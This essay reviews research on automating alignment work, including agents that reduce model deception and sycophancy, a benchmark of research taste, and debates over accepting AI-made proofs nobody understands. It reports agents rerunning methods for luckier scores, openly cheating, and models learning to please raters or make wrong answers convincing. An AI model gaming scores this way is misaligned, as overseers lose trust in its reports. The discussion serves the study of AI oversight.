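### Ten measurable failures

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is also easy to check in some areas and hard in others. Researchers can easily provoke and count some bad behaviour in current models, but they can't yet test other things, such as whether a safety method will still work on a much more capable model. Two studies from August 2026 tested AI models on different parts of this work.

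Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten failures to reduce, including deception, flattery, invented facts and leaks of private information. The models with these failures were small open ones with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then picked a method.
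2. It wrote a short paper describing the method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result.
3. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

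share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores 0, while one that closes 50% on all three scores 0.5. An ordinary average would have put the first method slightly ahead, 0.53 to 0.5.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on another benchmark they had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements mostly held up in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the response.

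For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. For each failure, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

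The comparison was unfair to the researchers, who had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. In a fairer test, they started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

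The methods may have damaged the models' general abilities in ways the scoring was too coarse to detect. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged these abilities, which they measured with questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With 200 test prompts, the rule could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so all ten models passed.

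Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training, and could do so only by creating training data. The best result scored 65% in a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for a developer that wants an older model to help align its successor, as long as the audit covers the failures that matter.

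### What the benchmarks supplied

The benchmarks removed much of the need for judgement, because people had already decided what would count as each failure. Sycophancy, for example, meant giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers from a model to check whether the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

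Because each idea could be scored quickly, the agents also didn't need to be good at choosing which ones to test. Testing a bad idea took half an hour on one chip, and every agent could use the result to try something else. A researcher who can test only two ideas a year has to be much better at choosing them. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and those working on the same failure usually settled on one familiar type of training.

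Testing on several benchmarks made it harder for the agents to succeed by accident. When the researchers had the agents improve a single benchmark, the result didn't carry over to other tests. The hidden benchmark helped show which improvements were real. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and none of those 39 became a reported result. In 26 of them, an agent had run the same method again in the hope of a luckier score, as the agents in Epoch AI's study did.

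Tasks like these are called "number-go-up" tasks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that developers can delegate them even to AI models they don't trust, because anyone can measure the result. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Chen and colleagues add that a new or rare failure has no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. A failure that appears only after an agent has worked for days may have a benchmark, but it would take a very long time to run.

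Agents that are given a score to raise can also lose sight of the question behind it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, found that such agents often misunderstood the spirit of a task and sometimes cheated openly. Each run left a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened. These are only case studies, but anyone who tried to supervise agents by checking how they work would have the same difficulty reading so much output.

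### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers have to decide whether an experiment is worth running before they run it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can make that decision as experienced safety researchers do. In each question, a model reads two proposals for safety research and picks the better one.

Nobody had carried out the proposals, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, so Baig and colleagues had to build an answer key from opinions. Four safety researchers scored the proposals in each group from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept only the judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

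The discussion and the selection greatly increased agreement among researchers. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If each pair of proposals has a correct answer and researchers make unrelated mistakes, two people who are each right 62% of the time would agree at about that rate (0.62² + 0.38²). After the discussions, agreement was 68% on the judgements with strong confidence. It was an estimated 77% for the final 92 pairs.

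The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Random guessing would match 46 on average, and would often land five or so above or below that. A score of 55 is fairly unusual for a single guesser but less so for the best of many, and Baig and colleagues report that almost all the models they tested scored within the range expected from guessing. But they found that Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

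General ability doesn't seem to help much. In the same test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the benchmark can't rank models reliably.

The gap between people and models may be smaller than the difference between 60% and 77%. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had talked over their judgements and the models hadn't. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

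More seriously, the answer key contains the researchers' opinions, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Someone could find out who was right by carrying out a random sample of the proposals, including the unpopular ones, and seeing which produced useful results. That would cost much more than the benchmark did, and people would still have to judge what was useful.

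### Whether skill carries over to tasks without a check

Many AI developers hope that models trained on checkable tasks will also become good at uncheckable ones. This hope needs four things to be true:

1. Training on checkable tasks makes models much better at those tasks.
2. Tasks without a check require mostly the same skills.
3. A model will use these skills even where nobody can reward it for being right.
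4. Somebody can find out whether it does.

The mathematical results of 2026 leave little doubt that training works for tasks with a reliable check. Training works less well when each check is slow and noisy, which may be why models in Epoch AI's test failed to invent a training method as good as the human one.

Some of the skills clearly overlap. In *TasteVal* (2026), Sherburn measured how well a model designs experiments, which also used to look like a matter of taste, and how well it draws conclusions from them. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so programming ability couldn't affect the comparison. On eight problems in AI research, the best human expert needed about 2.3 times as much computing (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37) to reach the same score as Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested.

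However, Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem and a score, so they didn't have to choose a problem, which is the part of research that TASTE is meant to measure. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer a question, and did badly despite their good engineering. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that if ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual work, feedback from experiments and proofs won't produce a good AI scientist unless it happens to teach conceptual work as well. The commenter expects companies to train for conceptual skill anyway, because customers will pay for it.

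The evidence is mixed on whether models use their skills on tasks where training gives no reward. Models trained on easy questions with reliable labels often do well on harder ones. In the 2024 experiments on misleading answers, models trained to be correct also misled people less often when their answers were wrong. Both findings suggest that good behavior learned in training can extend to cases the training didn't cover. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although they do well on other tests. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators says it is uncertain how far taste learned on checkable research will carry over, and suspects that models would already be much stronger if training on one hard-to-check task helped much with others.

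Training on checks can also teach habits that do harm elsewhere. Rerunning an experiment until the score is good can help a model pass tests, but on a task with no hidden benchmark, the same habit would produce false findings that nobody catches.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If skills carried over easily from the first kind to the second, the gap should be closing. Their main evidence for weakness on open-ended tasks is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which covered two papers. That study is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing, since measuring growth requires repeating the same open-ended test on successive models, which they plan to do regularly. The TASTE results are also consistent with a gap, but TASTE is a small benchmark of opinions.

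Finding out whether skill has carried over is the hardest part, because the tasks it needs to carry over to have no check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI agent tries to sabotage the research. A post with the same title explains that the results share assumptions and methods and the agents share their training, so the agents' mistakes are likely to coincide.

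As with proof checkers that share code, ten studies that agree are little better than one if they all rely on the same flawed measurement, but a reader could easily count them as independent evidence. Human researchers share blind spots too, but they come from different backgrounds and laboratories, while thousands of AI agents may be copies of one model.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) proposes a more modest plan that doesn't need skill to carry over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. Automated researchers would do experimental work that people can check, much of it aimed at finding better ways to evaluate everything else. For example, agents could test thousands of versions of debate on questions with known answers, and people would then use the best version to judge proposals and arguments that have no known answer. This seems less risky because the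 agents do only checkable work, but the improved oversight method must still work on questions unlike those used to select it.

### How science settles questions nobody could check

People have often reached correct conclusions that nobody could verify at first. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift. Nobody could measure the movement, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when magnetic patterns on the sea floor persuaded them. Satellites now measure the drift directly.

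Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has suggested using this history as a guide to training AI. He describes four ways in which people make progress, each with a counterpart in machine learning:

| How people make progress | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Ideas solve real problems or predict experiments | Reward a model for outcomes |
| Peers review one another's work | Reward a model for what a grader or a debate judge prefers |
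| People work on a problem for years in good faith and share what they find | Let a model think for a long time, then train it on the results |
| Markets pay people for being right early | Train a model to forecast, then reward ideas that change the forecasts |

Hubinger is sceptical of peer review. In several sciences, researchers learned to produce striking results that others couldn't replicate, and he blames the pressure to please reviewers. A model can learn to please raters in a similar way. He is more hopeful about long work in good faith and about markets, where investors can reward an idea before anyone has tested it because they expect the test to come.

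The comparison shows that a community can make progress without an answer key, but that progress depends on conditions an AI developer may not have. Geologists had fifty years to change their minds about Wegener, while a government or company dealing with a fast-moving technology may have months. People who replied to Hubinger added that science relies on most scientists being honest, and that its institutions are poor at catching those who aren't. A developer can't assume a model is honest when its honesty is one of the things in question.

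Markets also need an outcome eventually. A researcher who designs artificial markets for mathematical claims thinks that if no outcome ever arrived, traders could all settle on a false picture of the world and keep rewarding one another for it. He expects a small supply of testable claims would prevent this, but hasn't tried it yet. In another reply, someone asked how any of this helps with philosophy, which has no experiments to run or outcomes to bet on. The remaining method is to think in good faith for years, and developers could hand that work to AI only if they already had a model that was honest and good at philosophy.

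## Accepting results that nobody understands

Wegener was right that the continents move but wrong about why. The forces he suggested, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, are far too weak to move them, and many geologists rejected drift partly because nobody could name a stronger force. People who oversee AI now have the opposite problem with some results, which are almost certainly true even though nobody can explain them.

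Whether a claim is true, why it is true and whether to act on it are separate questions. Doctors have known for over a century that aspirin relieves pain. They learned why only in 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane found that it stops the body from making substances called prostaglandins. Parents could not tell from either fact whether to give aspirin to a child with flu, and in the 1980s health authorities began to warn against it because of a link with a rare and sometimes fatal illness.

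An overseer has to judge whether a result is true and, if somebody will act on it, whether acting on it would be wise. People disagree about whether the overseer also needs to know why the result is true. The argument goes back to the 1970s, when computers first did mathematical work that nobody could repeat by hand.

### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this result, known as the four-colour theorem, in 1976 by reducing it to a long list of cases and having a computer check them.

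The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be surveyable, so that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could do that with the proof of the four-color theorem. He argued that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on something like an experiment and had changed what they meant by "proof". Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon. At first they can follow Simon's proofs, but later they settle hard questions by writing "Simon says".

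Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that whether they can survey it doesn't affect whether it is a proof. If he was right, a better way of checking solves the problem. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, recounts how in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of Appel and Haken's proof that the kernel of a proof assistant could check. After that, nobody had to trust Appel and Haken's program.

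That dealt with the doubts about correctness, but the mathematician William Thurston thought there had been few to begin with. In a 1994 essay quoted in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026), he attributed the controversy to a "continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". Checking by computer doesn't satisfy that desire. Robin Thomas, who helped find a simpler computer proof in 1997, still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

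### Proof as a social process

In 1979, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading the proof, doubting it, simplifying it, teaching it and using it. A formal proof that a program works, they said, is too long and dull for anyone to do this, so it can't earn the same confidence. They added that real programs keep changing and have very complicated specifications.

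Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, replied to the journal in a *Letter to the Editor*. Commenting on the letter later, he said that the three had made some excellent observations but had offered a false choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

Experience since then has mostly favoured verification. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported more than 325 bugs in compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. One of the compilers they tested, CompCert, has a core with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and they found mistakes only in the parts that the proof didn't cover.

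The social process has also proved less reliable than the three suggested. Fukui describes how Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after it came out. Readers had trusted him and hadn't checked the hard technical parts. The process can also fail to settle whether a proof is correct. In 2018, two specialists reported a gap in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which they thought was beyond easy repair. A journal published the proof in 2021, but mathematicians generally still don't accept it.

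The remark about specifications has held up better, as the trouble people now have with Lean statements shows.

### Relying on experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that almost everyone believes things on evidence they have never seen and couldn't assess. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Hardwig concluded that you can have good reason to believe a claim if you have good reason to think someone else has the evidence for it. If you know much less than the experts, working it out for yourself may even be irrational, since you are more likely to get it wrong.

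Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that people need not blindly trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, because they can still compare the experts' track records, ask whether other experts agree and why, and look for conflicts of interest. An overseer can make the same checks on an AI model, although agreement between several copies of one model is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Hardwig's argument doesn't quite fit the newest results. In the physics case, the 99 authors together had the evidence, so readers were relying on people who each understood their own part of the work. Readers of some AI proofs may have no such people to rely on.

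### A proof without readers

Mathematicians received three AI-assisted results on 20 November 2026. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked them from most to least "digested". The first was a readable proof that a fluid without friction can blow up. The second was a proof about fluids with friction and no outside force, which had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The last was Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which existed only as Lean code.

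Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding his own proof. He later admitted that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. The real figure is about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Five days after the release, a rewrite had cut the 17 million lines of code to about 113,000, and three mathematicians had proposed a public project to produce a proof that people can read.

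Few people doubt that the hypothesis is now settled. According to Torres's summary, Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check there is, but thought that extracting the ideas would take years. The organisations behind Lean and its library declared "full confidence" and also left the explanation for later.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, had objected to this attitude a week earlier, over OpenAI's October results. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes what Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He won't say he knows a theorem until he has studied it and convinced himself. He has a point, since most people who accept the Riemann proof are trusting someone else about the definitions and the checkers. But anyone whose computer has enough memory can rerun the check,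 which is rarely true of an expert's judgement. Fukui thinks a small, public, repeatable procedure deserves more trust than one person's opinion of another.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that a result like this is incomplete. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and build on. They hold that a real solution needs both. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they add that a proof normally gives you reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because you could in principle go through it all yourself.

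This is partly a disagreement about the word "proof". If mathematicians refused to call Alpöge's code a proof, the hypothesis would be no less true. De Toffoli and Duede also accept that an intelligible argument may fail to establish its conclusion, and a possible example appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. Torres reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written without AI. A specialist had already spent months on the draft, but within about eight hours of the posting, readers were writing to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find.

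### What mathematicians fear losing

DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, make a harsher criticism in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), where they call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution". Producing a proof now takes almost no effort, but reading one takes as much human attention as before. They write that an unreadable proof from a machine doesn't function as a proof, because it carries only one bit of information, verified or not verified. They challenge the companies to pick one interesting result, send somebody to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and answer questions from the audience.

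Their case about attention is strong, but their case against the checkers is weaker. They argue that one undetected flaw in a shared library could invalidate everything built on it, because anything follows from a contradiction. That is true in logic, but in practice people can repair a checker and recheck all the old proofs, which nobody can do with a century of journal articles. They also blame the failure of the checker nanoda in July on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, although the two had different bugs.

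The most widely supported objection is *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Like Goedecke, they fear that answers to famous problems may now arrive without new ideas that other people can simplify, teach and eventually put in textbooks. In AI training terms, they are describing reward hacking, because AI could meet the whole discipline's measure of success, solving problems, without providing the understanding it stands for.

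In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis gives an example of what a list of true statements leaves out. He says the real innovation in one of his papers was its definitions. Once he had those, the main theorem was easy to prove, and one of the definitions later helped him solve a classical problem.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. Nguyen works at Google DeepMind, so he has a stake in the matter. The other respondent, the mathematician Levent Doğan, agrees with the medallists about understanding but notes that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. Hales puts reliability first, because science and engineering depend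 on it.

A correct proof can be of little use. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think that Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem probably has little lasting value, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem. They say the Lean check did matter for Navier–Stokes, because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible.

### Does oversight require understanding?

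The medallists are mainly worried about mathematics as a discipline. An overseer has a narrower question, which is whether to accept a result that nobody understands. The argument for refusing goes roughly like this:

1. A check covers only the property that somebody chose to check.
2. A result can do harm in ways that this property leaves out.
3. People can find such harms only if they understand how the result works.
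4. An overseer shouldn't accept a result until somebody has looked for them.

In 1976 Gary Miller published a test for whether a number n is prime, which tries n against a series of smaller numbers. A prime passes every trial. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, any other n fails for at least one number up to 2(ln n)², a limit that Eric Bach worked out later. For a 300-digit number, that means about 950,000 trials. Until November 2026, passing them all proved that n was prime only if the hypothesis was assumed to be true. The hypothesis is now a verified theorem, so the test no longer depends on that assumption, and a programmer who relies on it is no safer for knowing why the hypothesis holds.

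DeMillo and Lipton say that such conditional results are valuable whether or not the condition is true. That may be so for someone studying the ideas, but someone who wants to be certain that n is prime needs a result that doesn't depend on an unproven condition.

When a theorem's proof has been checked, it is hard to find a harm that the check missed. People can misuse a theorem, for example to break a code, but that danger comes from the result itself, and reading the proof wouldn't reduce it. People do have to understand the statement. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula, which holds that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. For a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler's definition hadn't ruled out such solids, and mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula applied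 to.

Suppose an AI model designs a painkiller, and a trial of 3,000 people finds that it works. The trial would probably miss a fatal reaction that occurs in one patient in 10,000, because the chance that it includes even one such case is only 26%, and doctors could easily attribute a single death to something else.

Understanding how something works can help people see which risks to check for. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which was easier on the stomach than older drugs, went on sale in 1999. The same year, researchers studying how such drugs work found that the drugs reduce a substance that helps prevent blood clots, and suggested that this might endanger the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those on a placebo.

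But it took a trial to confirm the harm, so understanding wasn't the only way to find it. A plausible explanation can also mislead. Doctors in the 1980s gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, reasoning that irregular beats often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in a large trial reported in 1989, patients on two of the drugs died about two and a half times as often as patients on a placebo.

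A program can be unsafe even when there is a valid proof that it gives the right answers. Suppose a model writes a program that checks passwords, along with a Lean proof that it accepts the right password and rejects all others. The program compares the letters in order and stops at the first wrong one, so a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, but an attacker who can time the program precisely can find the right one a letter at a time, in at most 208 guesses.

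Somebody who read the code might notice this, but only if they had heard of timing attacks. Once people understand how these attacks steal passwords, they can add a requirement that every guess take the same time, and a computer can check a proof of that without anyone reading the program.

People can therefore find hidden harms without understanding how a result works, through long trials, monitoring and knowledge of how similar things went wrong before. Each of these methods can miss harms, and for a new kind of drug or program with few precedents, knowing how it works may be the best guide available. How much an overseer should insist on understanding a result depends on what the other checks miss, how bad a mistake would be, and whether the decision can be reversed, as it can when a hospital withdraws a drug.

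### Explanations that nobody can check

One remedy is to have the model explain its result. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say what they did and which steps needed new ideas, and a company could hand this duty to its model. But the explanation would also need oversight. Experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing, and there is no apparent reason why explanations would be an exception. Avigad and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's written proofs differ from the Lean versions in subtle or significant ways.

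A computer can check parts of an explanation. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides Alpöge's argument into 14 components and marks which steps were checked separately. It notes that the hardest estimate rests mostly on the check of the complete proof. Another guide, which Fukui describes, is 265 pages long and reduces the central inequality to 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove. Readers of either guide can tell which sentences are backed by a check.

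People can test whether an explanation is useful even when no proof checker can confirm it, as with "the key idea is to imitate an older argument about a simpler kind of number system". Researchers could make a hundred small changes to the lemmas in a proof, such as dropping a condition or strengthening a bound, and have models prove or disprove each altered version in Lean. They would then give the explanation to one of two groups of mathematicians and ask both groups to predict which versions are true. If the group with the explanation did no better, the explanation would have given its readers little more than a feeling of understanding. Similarly, if a drug is said to work by blocking a certain protein, a laboratory can test whether it has no effect on cells without that protein, as the explanation implies.

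A bad explanation of a verified theorem mostly wastes mathematicians' time, because the theorem is still true. But a bad explanation of a drug could reassure doctors who would otherwise have kept looking for side effects, as the theory about irregular heartbeats presumably did.

Even an accurate explanation can leave out the important part. A model could truthfully say that its password-checking program compares letters in order and stops at the first mismatch, without mentioning that an attacker could use the response times to work out the password. The explanation would still be useful, because a reader who knew about timing attacks could spot the danger.
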